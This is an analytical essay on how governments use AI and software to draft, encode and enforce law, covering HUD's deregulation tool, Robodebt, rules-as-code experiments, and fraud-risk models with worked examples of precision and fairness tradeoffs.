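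The test also favours deletion. Many regulations are lawful and useful even though no statute explicitly requires them. A reviewer may keep such a section because the agency's mission depends on it, but must justify doing so. Whether a statute requires a rule thus becomes a measurable proxy for whether the rule serves the law's purpose, which is the kind of goal displacement described earlier.

The yes or no in the spreadsheet is based on nine criteria. Some are legal, such as whether the regulation has a clear basis in the statute. Others concern whether its costs appear to outweigh the public benefits, or whether it unjustifiably impedes innovation. Yet the slide on the model's inputs lists only legal texts. A statute does not show how many tenants a safety rule protects or what it costs their landlords, so with those inputs the model could answer such questions only from its training data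 or from hints in the prompts, which ran to more than 8,000 words. The nine criteria are public, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that HUD withheld over 100 other documents about how the DOGE team used AI to choose regulations.

It is unclear how much came of this. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* cites a person familiar with the released documents, who said that they do not show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation, and that the government's official journal would not show it either. HUD's public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool. The January 2026 deadline has passed. Nicholas Bagley, an administrative law specialist, told the Post that attempts to get around the legal limits on repeal generally "don't stick". The documented work is therefore a trial review in which staff found errors, far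 less than was planned. The approach has spread, though. Democracy Forward reports that the White House budget office has rolled out a version of SweetREX, and Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported its own tool for identifying regulations to rescind.

### Whether proofreading is enough

American courts set aside agency rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". As Ascher explains, a rule fails this test if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expertise. The agency must also consider and respond to public comments, and it may not fully prejudge important substantive questions. Lawyers call the underlying requirement reasoned decision-making.

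None of these tests mentions who wrote the text. Junior staff have always drafted rules for their superiors to sign, and a court might accept sound reasons whatever their source. Ascher thinks there are reasonable arguments that an agency must do more than proofread a model's output to meet its duties, though no court has yet tested them. The agency would have to confirm independently that the reasoning is complete and reliable, which might take about as much human judgment as an ordinary rulemaking. Courts reviewing agencies' use of computer models have already insisted that the agency remains responsible for the policy decision.

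Proofreading the late-declaration rule can miss flaws in its justification. Suppose the draft says that a 50-euro penalty will encourage recipients to declare on time. A proofreader can correct the citation of the statute and check the amount. But only somebody who has looked into why recipients are late can judge whether the claim is true, and saying whether a reminder would have worked as well requires having considered other measures. If nobody has done either, the reasons in the document are not the agency's reasons for acting.

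Sceptics also doubt that officials will keep doing this thinking once they stop drafting. Ascher quotes the administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Skerry, in *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, objects that invented facts could reach a final rule unchecked.

Others see language models as a useful research aid, and Ascher partly agrees, though he opposes the transport department's plan. In *Some First Principles* he argues that models can review legal and policy literature, set out competing views, critique a proposal to expose its weaknesses, and improve prose. Their role would be like that of law clerks or junior attorneys, whose mistakes senior officials have always had to catch. Academics who spoke to ProPublica also thought the technology could save time under close supervision. The argument becomes stronger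 as agencies lose staff, since a future administration may have too few people for the work it needs to do.

Ascher separates good uses from bad ones by asking whether checking the output takes less work than doing the task. A lawyer can easily check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one judgment, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant precedent would mean repeating the research. Summaries of comments are a borderline case, because an official may have to read all the comments to know whether the summary left out something important. An agency could run the model on comments from past rulemakings and compare the results with its own earlier analysis. That would measure the typical quality of the summaries, but a model that usually summarizes well could still leave out the twenty comments about screen readers.

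The time targets are more troubling than the use of a model. A draft that takes 20 minutes does no harm if staff then spend months examining it, but a target of 30 days from the idea to a complete draft leaves them little time to do so. The White House's review and the public comments come only after that. Ascher proposes that an agency generate no more text than its staff can properly evaluate. Better models will make fewer factual mistakes, which removes one objection, but fluent and accurate drafts also give reviewers less reason to ask why a rule takes the form it does. Officials lose little by letting a model write up a rule if they have already settled its aim, main options and exceptions, but they are in a much weaker position if they first see these in a finished draft.

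### The United Arab Emirates

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' Cabinet approved a new office that would use AI to help draft laws, follow their effects and suggest amendments. In September 2026 it approved a Cabinet AI Adviser. Al Amir (2026) reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that 32 specialised assistants will analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely effects, review practice abroad and make recommendations to ministers.

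The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said the aim was "faster and more accurate decisions". A forecast of what a law will cost can be accurate, but a decision to accept that cost for another aim is a judgment that can be wise or unwise, with no correct answer to compare it with. A system that tracks the effects of laws and proposes changes also needs a measure of success, and whoever chooses that measure will influence which laws come up for amendment.

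A federal decree-law followed in December 2026. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, reports that it lets federal bodies use AI in their functions and decisions without separate amendments to each law. Under the Australian guidance, by contrast, authority is sought in the particular statute. The decree-law prohibits AI systems from exercising discretionary powers, much as section 35a does in Germany, but allows them to support analysis and formulate recommendations. People must be told about any substantive role AI played in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them, and they keep their existing rights to object and seek review.

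The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports the central requirement, which is human review of AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures. In Al Amir's more qualified account, the oversight has to be proportionate to the risks and to how autonomous the system is, so a brief look may suffice for some outputs. Much depends on the general regulations, which the Cabinet has yet to issue. The ban on machine discretion also does not rule out officials routinely accepting what a system recommends, as the Dutch grant officials did when they pressed the button.

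### Goals from legislators, commands from machines

All these programmes still produce a text that people can read and dispute. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2016) imagine a further step, in which lawmakers would enact only goals and machines would translate them into simple commands, called micro-directives, one for every possible situation. When a citizen faces a legal choice, the machine would select the right micro-directive and communicate it.

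A driver, for instance, might see "47 miles per hour" on the dashboard, a limit calculated for that car on that bend in the rain. This limit is as clear as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard. Unlike a fixed limit, it could fall in thick fog and rise briefly so that the driver can make way for an ambulance. Variable motorway limits are a crude version of the same idea.

The difficulty begins when lawmakers state more than one goal. Suppose a statute's goals are safe and quick travel, and a machine has to set the speed on a 10-mile road that carries 3 million trips a year. The injury figures below are invented. At 50 miles per hour, drivers spend 600,000 hours a year on the road and 4 people suffer serious injuries. At 60, the figures are 500,000 hours and 7 injuries, and at 70, about 429,000 hours and 11 injuries.

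No speed is best on both counts, so the machine needs a weight, *w*, for the number of hours of travel that count as much as one serious injury. It can then choose the speed with the lowest total cost:

total cost = hours of travel + *w* × serious injuries

| Weight of one injury | Cost at 50 mph | Cost at 60 mph | Cost at 70 mph | Speed chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 640,000 | 570,000 | 539,000 | 70 |
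| 25,000 hours | 700,000 | 675,000 | 704,000 | 60 |
| 50,000 hours | 800,000 | 850,000 | 979,000 | 50 |

Every row uses the same data, and even with perfect predictions the chosen limit would depend on the weight. It drops from 70 to 60 when the weight passes about 17,900 hours, and from 60 to 50 at about 33,300. More data would improve the estimates of hours and injuries but could not determine what the weight should be. Setting the weight involves further choices. If the designers value time by what people earn, roads used by well-paid commuters will get higher limits. Counting an injury to a child on the pavement the same as an injury to a speeding driver is also a moral judgment.

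A legislature could write the weight into the statute, or an agency could propose one and take comments. Transport departments already publish values for travel time and for preventing injuries, which they use to compare road schemes. An explicit weight might improve democratic control, since a parliament can debate one number more easily than thousands of speed limits.

Legislators have reasons to avoid that debate, however. A bill that promises safe and quick roads can win votes from people who disagree about how much delay is acceptable to prevent an injury, and under an ordinary statute legislators can leave that disagreement to officials and courts. A machine needs a number for this tradeoff before it can issue its first command. If the statute does not contain one, a designer has to supply it, or a model may infer it from past speed limits and so preserve whatever balance earlier officials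 struck.

Casey and Niblett expect micro-directives to adapt to new situations without further action by legislatures or courts. Under a duty to drive with due care, judges work out how much risk is acceptable as they decide crash cases, and a higher court can correct them. With micro-directives, the weight given to safety would settle most of this in advance. A driver who thought a command to drive at 47 was unreasonable would have to challenge that weight, and a court could hear the challenge properly only if someone had recorded the weight and who chose it.

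## Turning a statute into computer code

When an agency wants software to apply a statute, a programmer has to settle the meaning of any unclear word in advance for everyone, and may do so without noticing that the word has two meanings. Officials who apply a statute by hand can leave the meaning of an unclear word open until a case depends on it.

### From a sentence to a program

Suppose the housing benefit scheme also contains this sentence: "The benefit falls by 50 cents for every euro of monthly income above 900 euros." The programmer first splits it into conditions that are either true or false: the person receives the benefit, the person had income in a given month, and that income was more than 900 euros. This step mostly follows the grammar, though a programmer can easily miss an exception elsewhere in the statute.

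The next step is to define the terms. "Income" might mean pay before or after tax, and it might include birthday gifts. "Monthly" is also ambiguous, because the sentence allows a program either to count pay when it arrives or to spread annual pay evenly over twelve months. Suppose a cleaner earns 200 euros a week and is paid on Fridays. In a year with 52 Fridays, four months have five Fridays and the other eight have four. If the program counts pay when it arrives, the cleaner has an income of 1,000 euros in each month with five Fridays and loses 200 euros of benefit over the year. If the program spreads the annual pay of 10,400 euros over twelve months, the monthly income is about 867 euros and the cleaner loses nothing.

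Each fact then needs a source of data. Payslips show what somebody earned in a month, but recipients have to send them in. The government already has tax records, but they may show only the total for the year. Agencies have a reason to prefer the records they already hold, even if those records measure something slightly different from what the statute describes.

The agency has to decide how to round. If it rounds every deduction up to the next whole euro, recipients lose about 50 cents a month on average, or 6 million euros a year if a million people have deductions. It also has to set a tolerance, such as ignoring overpayments of less than 20 euros. The program needs an instruction for missing data. If an employer has not reported a recipient's pay, the program could assume that the pay was zero, reuse last month's figure, stop the benefit or pass the case to an official. Stopping the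 benefit leaves the recipient without money because the employer was late, while assuming zero pay means the agency may pay too much.

A lawyer can check whether the programmer has split the sentence correctly. Most later steps have several defensible answers unless the statute settles them, and each answer costs somebody money, so choosing one is a policy decision. Somebody with authority to make policy should make that decision and record the reasons, but often nobody does. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examined the regulation that software applies to tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, and found that it was often unclear, so programmers were deciding what was legally correct.

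### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment presented in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues measured how much such choices can differ. They chose speeding because the offence seems to need no interpretation. An in-car sensor recorded the car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to find violations and issue mock tickets.

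According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were computer science students at the West Point military academy and had two weeks for the task. They received the speed data from a Toyota Prius and a file of the speed limits along the route. One group had to implement "the letter of the law" and another had to follow its intent. A third group received an oral briefing and worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed.

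Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. If a sensor takes a reading every second, a driver who spends ten minutes just above the limit could receive 600 tickets from one program, one ticket from another that treats the ten minutes as a single offence, and none from a third that allows a tolerance. Hills caused some of the violations, taking the car above the limit even with its cruise control set to that limit.

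Part of the spread was deliberate, since the groups had different instructions. A real police force would also soon notice a program that issued 600 tickets to one driver. Smaller differences would be harder to spot. If a car drops below the limit for two seconds and then speeds up again, one program may count two offences and another only one, and neither result looks wrong on its own. The researchers concluded that results could vary widely unless the legislature or the police took precautions, such as writing a specification and testing the software rigorously. They later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all said no except one, who would agree if she could write in a secret exemption for herself.

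A common proposal is to put a lawyer on the development team. Escher, Bilik and colleagues tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), using an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code. Fifteen teams each built a tool to tell users how the law applied to their circumstances. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams' tools mostly gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not recognise the errors. These were students in a short exercise, and an experienced legislative drafter might have done better. But a lawyer who cannot read the program can correct only the mistakes that the programmer mentions.

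### Questions about begging in Colorado

Real agencies have made such errors too. The legal scholar Danielle Citron described several in *Technological Due Process* (2008), including some in the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state used to decide who qualified for public assistance. As Escher and colleagues recount, the software asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term found in no legal text or administrative guidance. Citron also found that government contractors often left testing out of their proposals to lower their bids.

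Citron argued that programmers who distort a rule in this way have in effect made a new one. In Colorado, the programmers' additions went into force without the notice and comment that new rules normally need, and an applicant who read the regulations would not have found them.

### Robodebt

The Australian government claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people who did not owe them because of a single choice about which data to use. Australian law reduces some welfare payments as a recipient's fortnightly earnings rise, but the tax office's figures from employers cover longer periods, often a whole year. For years the welfare agency, Centrelink, had compared those figures with the earnings that recipients reported. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk because each investigation took time and money.

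In July 2016 the government began to replace the officers' work with an automated system, which the press later named Robodebt. The system notified people of a discrepancy and asked them to explain it. If they did not supply their fortnightly earnings, it spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

A simplified rule shows the effect. Suppose the first A$150 of fortnightly earnings does not reduce the benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other half. The person earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

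| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct deduction from benefit | No benefit paid | A$0 |
| Deduction after averaging | No benefit paid | A$425 |

The deduction is half of the A$850 above the free amount. Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,525, although the person's fortnightly reports and the tax office's total are both correct.

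Averaging can help people, and it would have saved the cleaner in the earlier example 200 euros a year. It was wrong in Australia because the law based each payment on earnings in that fortnight, while the calculation counted wages from months of work as income in months of unemployment. It would have given the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. But many people on benefits have irregular work or claim for only part of a year, so the method was least reliable for the people the government used it on.

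Robodebt made recipients prove that they did not owe a debt, often with payslips from several years earlier, although a creditor normally has to prove that a debt exists. Some debts went back further than the tax office tells people to keep records, and the notices did not explain how the agency had calculated the amount. A Senate committee found that the department had a fundamental conflict of interest, because it recouped more money when people found it harder to prove what they had earned.

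Officers used to investigate a discrepancy before the agency claimed a debt. The government estimated that without this check the system could issue 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases officers had investigated in a year. By January 2017 it had issued 169,000. In the 2015 budget, the government forecast that the scheme would recover A$1.5 billion, but by September 2019 the agency had spent A$606 million to recoup A$785 million, much of which it later had to repay.

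In November 2019 the government agreed to Federal Court orders declaring the averaging unlawful. In May 2020 it announced it would scrap the scheme and repay 470,000 debts in full. Some people had gone without food or fallen into severe debt, and some had died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

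In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt a "costly failure of public administration" that did human as well as financial harm. It referred several people for possible prosecution or other action. It also found that Scott Morrison, who had helped introduce the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister, had misled Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission afterwards concluded that Morrison had relied on departmental advice. In 2024, a former head of the department was separately found to have breached public service rules 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice about averaging.

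These findings make it hard to blame the programmers alone. Robodebt involved no machine learning, and anyone could have checked its central calculation on paper. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that the developers could have followed standards proposed by lawyers and state officials but prioritized an efficient design that saved the government money. Automation let the department repeat a legal mistake hundreds of thousands of times before a court examined it.

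The lawsuits have continued into 2026. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement worth A$1.872 billion, which included A$751 million in repayments and the cancellation of all remaining debts. That settlement predated the royal commission's findings. In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved another A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

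In September 2026 parliament passed a bill to facilitate the payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government had promised to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests so that it would not reduce anyone's benefits. The deadline for paying it is the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Caulfield (2026) reported in August that the company that financed the class action had gone to the appeals court over its payout (*Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

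### Rules as code

Some reformers want governments to write the code themselves, together with the law. Diver describes these "rules as code" proposals in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* and quotes a definition used by the OECD, which covers drafting legislation, regulation and policy in languages that computers can read and use.

Everyone who builds software for a law now has to interpret the law afresh. The French tax authority has used a custom language from 1990 to calculate what each taxpayer owes under about 3,500 pages of tax code. The language is fragile and hard to maintain, according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), and researchers have been working with the authority to replace it. In the United States, millions of people file their taxes with TurboTax, leaving the interpretation to a private company. At the conference where Hartzog presented the speeding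 experiment, the legal scholar Harry Surden remarked that the IRS accepts the program's many judgments more or less without question.

In *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), Coppola programmed the admissible readings of the Italian electoral law and ran them on the votes of the 2022 general election. The deputies elected from the same votes differed between some readings. With an official program, somebody would at least have chosen a reading before the votes came in.

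Drafting text and code together could also reveal gaps while a legislature can still close them. A programmer working on the housing benefit would have to ask which month a Friday's pay belongs to, and a minister could answer before the vote on the bill. This is probably the best argument for rules as code, and it holds even if no computer ever decides a case.

Legislators would still have to trust code that few of them can read. The developers of Catala, a programming language for statutes, gave lawyers a two-hour course and showed them a program with a deliberate bug. *Catala* (2021) reports that seven of the lawyers certified that the code did exactly what the law provided, and that two of these seven spotted the bug. The developers found this very encouraging after so little training, and the French lawyers were probably unfamiliar with the American tax law in question. A parliament would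 need a better detection rate before relying on such a review.

People who know both law and code also disagree about how to encode legislation. In a small experiment described in *ICAIL 2021*, three people separately encoded the same legislation, and their rules were 16 per cent similar in the first week and 38 per cent similar in the second. The researchers noted that they had no definitive account of what the legislature intended, so even complete agreement would not have proved the encodings correct.

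*A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale, 2019) raises a more basic objection, that code is meant to remove ambiguity and flexibility, which legal language often has for good reasons. Pasquale expects most efforts to rewrite legal rules as code to fail, as attempts to replace all standards with rules have failed. Human judgment also remains in law when software replaces officials and judges, because responsibility passes to the people who write the software. Pasquale therefore wants particular people to answer for each automated judgment and explain it in ordinary language.

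The point about flexibility is persuasive for the hardship waiver, where an official needs room to respond to circumstances nobody foresaw. It is less persuasive for the word "monthly", because once an agency has automated the income rule, the vague wording no longer gives the cleaner any flexibility and only hides the choice somebody made about its meaning. The demand for a responsible person applies to both, and rules as code could help meet it if the published program recorded who chose each reading and why. Pasquale does not oppose all automation, and sees nothing wrong with getting a fishing licence from a chatbot.

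Diver distinguishes legality from legalism. Under legality, citizens have some part in making rules and can argue about what those rules ought to mean in a particular case. Under legalism, rules are commands and citizens only comply. A written rule has no effect until someone interprets it, which gives a citizen a chance to object, whereas self-executing code can stop a payment before anyone has considered the case. Diver places the proposals on a spectrum. At one end, code only adds information to a legal text, for instance to make it easier to search. At the other, the legislature enacts the code itself as law and computers enforce it automatically, much as Casey and Niblett imagine for their micro-directives.

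Most supporters want something more modest. For Matthew Waddington, whom Diver quotes, rules as code is more a way to help people work with law than a way to automate decisions. But even a modest tool can gain authority that nobody gave it. If an official website calculates a benefit and everybody treats the result as correct, the calculator has in practice replaced the statute.

It therefore matters whether the text or the code prevails when they conflict. If the text prevails, a court can correct the program, as the Dutch court did when designers misread the rules on students' travel expenses. *When logic lays down the law* raises the opposite possibility, that the algorithm itself becomes the official law. This would end disputes about translation, but if the Robodebt program had been the official law, averaging would have been lawful by definition. Parliament would have had to enact the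 program first, and somebody might have noticed the problem during the debate. Once it was enacted, though, people with false debts would have had no separate text to rely on in court.

### Language models as translators

Language models can now write these programs, which makes coding a statute much cheaper but also makes it more important to check the result. Researchers usually grade a program against answers from someone who has read the same law. If that person misread the law, a program can score well by repeating the error.

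Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, instead used companies' own statements as the answer key. Listed companies in South Korea state in every annual report whether they count as a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements, each covering one company in one year, along with every version of the relevant rules. Working out a company's status can require at least five provisions, spread over a statute, a decree, annexes and transitional clauses at the end of amending laws.

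Bae first wrote a program by hand. It agreed with the companies' statements in 83 to 86 per cent of cases, and in 89 to 90 per cent after Bae added one transitional provision, which let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Anyone who coded only the main text would have missed this provision. Its meaning was also open to dispute, but a program has to adopt one reading. In 189 cases where two readings gave different results, the statements matched Bae's reading 130 times, which favours it but does not settle the question.

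Four language models then wrote programs from different selections of the law. In Bae's preregistered comparison, no way of selecting provisions worked best for all four. When a model received the right provisions, its program came closer to Bae's own reading, but the improvement was smaller when measured against the companies' statements. Some of that difference comes from the test's design, but it still suggests that the usual way of grading can make legal programs look better than they are.

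In other tests that Bae reviews, models also had trouble with changes in the law. In a 2025 study, models incorporating amendments into German statutes got the text exactly right in only half of single-step updates. A 2026 test of nine models on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the introduction of a new civil code found a strong bias towards the newer law. In Bae's American comparison, applying the previous year's tax law changed the tax due by 1 per cent or more on half of the returns.

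Better models will probably find the right version more often, but the answer key will still be unreliable because it comes from companies' statements, and the companies may all have misunderstood the law in the same way. Similarly, if researchers had graded a benefits program against Centrelink's own debt decisions from 2017, a program that averaged incomes would have scored very well.

Language models may be more useful for finding the choices in a statute than for making them. In another 2026 study that Bae cites, Vernie and Grabmair used a logic tool to find the inputs on which programs written by language models from European Union provisions disagreed. An agency could do the same with its own statute before automating it. If one program cuts the cleaner's benefit and another does not, an official learns that "monthly" can be read in two ways and can choose between them openly. The method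 fails where every model makes the same assumption, so the agency would still need people who know the law and the recipients to look for readings that no program adopted.

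## Choosing what a profile predicts and whom it flags

A lawyer can check a program that applies the income rule against the wording of the statute. The lawyer can hardly do the same for a model that picks out likely fraudsters, because a statute that forbids fraud rarely specifies whom the agency should suspect first. The people who build the profile decide that. They choose what the model predicts, the past cases it learns from, the facts it receives about each person, the threshold score, and what happens to anyone who scores above it.

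### The target and the past cases

Suppose the housing benefit agency wants to find fraud, meaning deliberate deception. It has no list of everyone who deceived it, so it trains a model on the findings investigators recorded in its files. The model therefore predicts which cases past investigators would have recorded as fraud. This target leaves out fraudsters who were never caught and includes recipients who misread a form and were too tired or frightened to dispute the finding.

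Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a target of this kind in a model that scores requests for advances, which are paid to people still waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in a public register, describes the target only as "based on historic Advances outcome data". A separate fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct if an official then refuses to pay. If an official refuses because a claimant could not prove an address in time, that might therefore count as a fraud that the model found.

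Amsterdam chose an even less precise target for Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model. The model was trained on data from 3,400 earlier investigations. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to treat that group as more likely to commit fraud, as the researcher Sennay Ghebreab warns in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

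New cases do not necessarily correct such errors. The Guardian's 2023 graphic *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* shows the outcome of each review going back into the algorithm. If officials review only high scorers, the model gets no data on fraud among low scorers, much as bail records don't show whether jailed defendants would have appeared in court. One remedy is to review some low scorers at random, as DWP does with advances.

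The choice of target also determines which problem the agency works on. A model that predicts large overpayments will tend to select big families, because they receive more money. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. Such an algorithm would use much the same records.

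### The inputs

A profile's inputs can bring back the snap judgments that automation was supposed to remove. In Rotterdam, an algorithm ranked welfare recipients on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The algorithm applied these criteria to every recipient it ranked, while the Dutch official who refused a grant to a student with a car judged only one student at a time.

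Amsterdam chose its inputs more carefully. Smart Check used 15, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies, facts such as a postcode that can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic group. But even a neutral input can work against a scheme's purpose. People with insecure housing move often, so they may score higher because of their number of addresses, even though they are among those welfare is meant to help.

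Leaving out a characteristic also does not ensure similar results for the groups concerned. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain looked into DWP's advances model after reports of possible discrimination. The watchdog closed the matter without further action after it was assured that nationality was not an input. Yet DWP's own assessment found that the model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals.

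### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 100,000 people receive the housing benefit and 1 per cent of them, or 1,000 people, commit fraud. A model catches 80 per cent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 800 fraudsters and 4,950 honest recipients, so only 13.9 per cent of the 5,750 people flagged committed fraud.

Most of the flags are false because honest recipients outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1, and even a small error rate among so many honest people produces many false flags. The model's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. It depends on the base rate *b*, which is the share of people who commit fraud; the catch rate *s*, the share of fraudsters whom the model flags; and the false positive rate *f*, the share of honest people whom it flags.

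precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With the figures above, this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 13.9 per cent. If 20 per cent of recipients committed fraud, the same model would have a precision of 80 per cent. An agency therefore cannot expect a precision figure from one scheme to hold in another.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this model. It classifies nearly 95 per cent of recipients correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99 per cent of them. Comparisons with chance can also mislead. According to DWP's assessment, its advances model is around three times as effective at finding fraud as a random control group. The model in the example is almost 14 times as effective as picking people at random, yet 86 per cent of its flags are false.

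The agency can reduce false flags by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more fraud. The second row of the table below shows the model already described, and the other rows use invented figures to show what the same model might do at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Fraudsters flagged | Honest people flagged | Precision | Fraudsters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 14,850 | 5.7% | 100 |
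| Medium | 800 | 4,950 | 13.9% | 200 |
| High | 500 | 990 | 33.6% | 500 |
| Very high | 200 | 99 | 66.9% | 800 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 300 more fraudsters and flags 3,960 more honest people, about 13 for each extra fraudster. Lowering it from medium to low flags 99 more honest people for each extra fraudster. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how many honest people the agency may investigate to catch one more fraudster. Statistics cannot settle that question, just as traffic data could not settle how much weight to give an injury.

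In practice, staffing may determine the threshold. An agency with enough investigators for 1,500 cases a year will choose the high one. If it later replaces the first interview with an automatic letter, it can use the low threshold, and nearly 14,000 more honest people may receive a letter accusing them of wrongdoing.

### The action a flag triggers

The harm from the 4,950 false flags depends on what happens after a flag. A reminder to check the figures on a form takes an honest recipient a few minutes to deal with, while a stopped payment may mean missing the rent.

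DWP used to put Universal Credit claims on hold when its system flagged them. Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs that the department had ended this as a routine practice after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. For advances, the department reports a median delay of one day when the model flags a request and an official then approves it. Up to half of these claimants may wait longer, but a short delay is much easier to bear than an open-ended suspension.

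An agency can also change a policy by altering what a risk tool recommends, without changing how it scores people. Around 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, which used facts such as criminal record and family ties to rate how dangerous an arrested immigrant was and how likely to abscond. The tool could recommend detention or release, and an officer made the decision. In 2017 the agency removed the option to recommend release, Reuters reported the following year.

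In 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, challenged detention practices at the agency's New York office. According to figures they published, officers there released about 47 per cent of the people rated low risk from 2013 to June 2017, and about 3 per cent from then until September 2019.

The altered tool may not explain the whole fall. The Trump administration wanted more immigrants detained, and officers might have released fewer people under any tool. But a "low risk" rating could previously support release, whereas the altered software could not recommend release for anyone. An auditor who tested only the accuracy of the ratings would have missed the change.

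### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

An agency may want its model to treat groups equally, but equal treatment has several meanings that can conflict. Suppose 10 per cent of housing benefit recipients in a northern district commit fraud and 20 per cent in a southern one. The model has the same catch rate and false positive rate in both.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
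| Fraudsters | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudsters flagged (80%) | 800 | 1,600 |
| Honest people flagged (5%) | 450 | 400 |
| Precision | 64% | 80% |

An honest person is equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either district. But 36 per cent of flags in the north are wrong, compared with 20 per cent in the south, so investigators who treat all flags alike will be too suspicious of flagged northerners.

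The agency might instead want flags to be equally reliable in both districts. Suppose it improves the model for the north so that it still catches 800 fraudsters but flags only 200 honest people. Precision is then 80 per cent in both districts, but the false positive rate is 2.2 per cent in the north and 5 per cent in the south. An honest southerner is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest northerner.

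No adjustment removes this conflict. For any group, the precision formula can be rearranged as follows:

fraudsters flagged / honest people flagged = (*s* / *f*) × (*b* / (1 − *b*))

If two groups have the same *s* and *f* but different base rates, the first factor on the right is the same for both groups and the second differs. The ratio on the left therefore differs too, and so does precision. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal, the model makes no false flags, or the model catches nobody, which would make it useless. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this result in 2017, in work on scores that predict reoffending.

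Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most. Equal precision makes a flag equally likely to be correct in every group, which helps investigators. Equal false positive rates protect honest people from extra suspicion because of the group they belong to. Some people would flag the same share of each group, so that no district gets more attention than another, even if this means missing more fraud in the south.

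The agency could also set a different threshold for each group to equalise one of these measures, but it would then treat people with the same score differently, which discrimination law may forbid. The formulas also don't show whether the base rates are accurate, because fraud records, like speeding fines, partly reflect where the authorities looked.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance, based on what parents expect to earn and how much care they expect to use, and settles the amount later. Parents can easily make honest mistakes in their estimates. From 2013 the administration used a risk model, trained on earlier applications, to predict which applications were likely to be incorrect. Officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020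 the Dutch data protection authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of why the model had given an application a high score.

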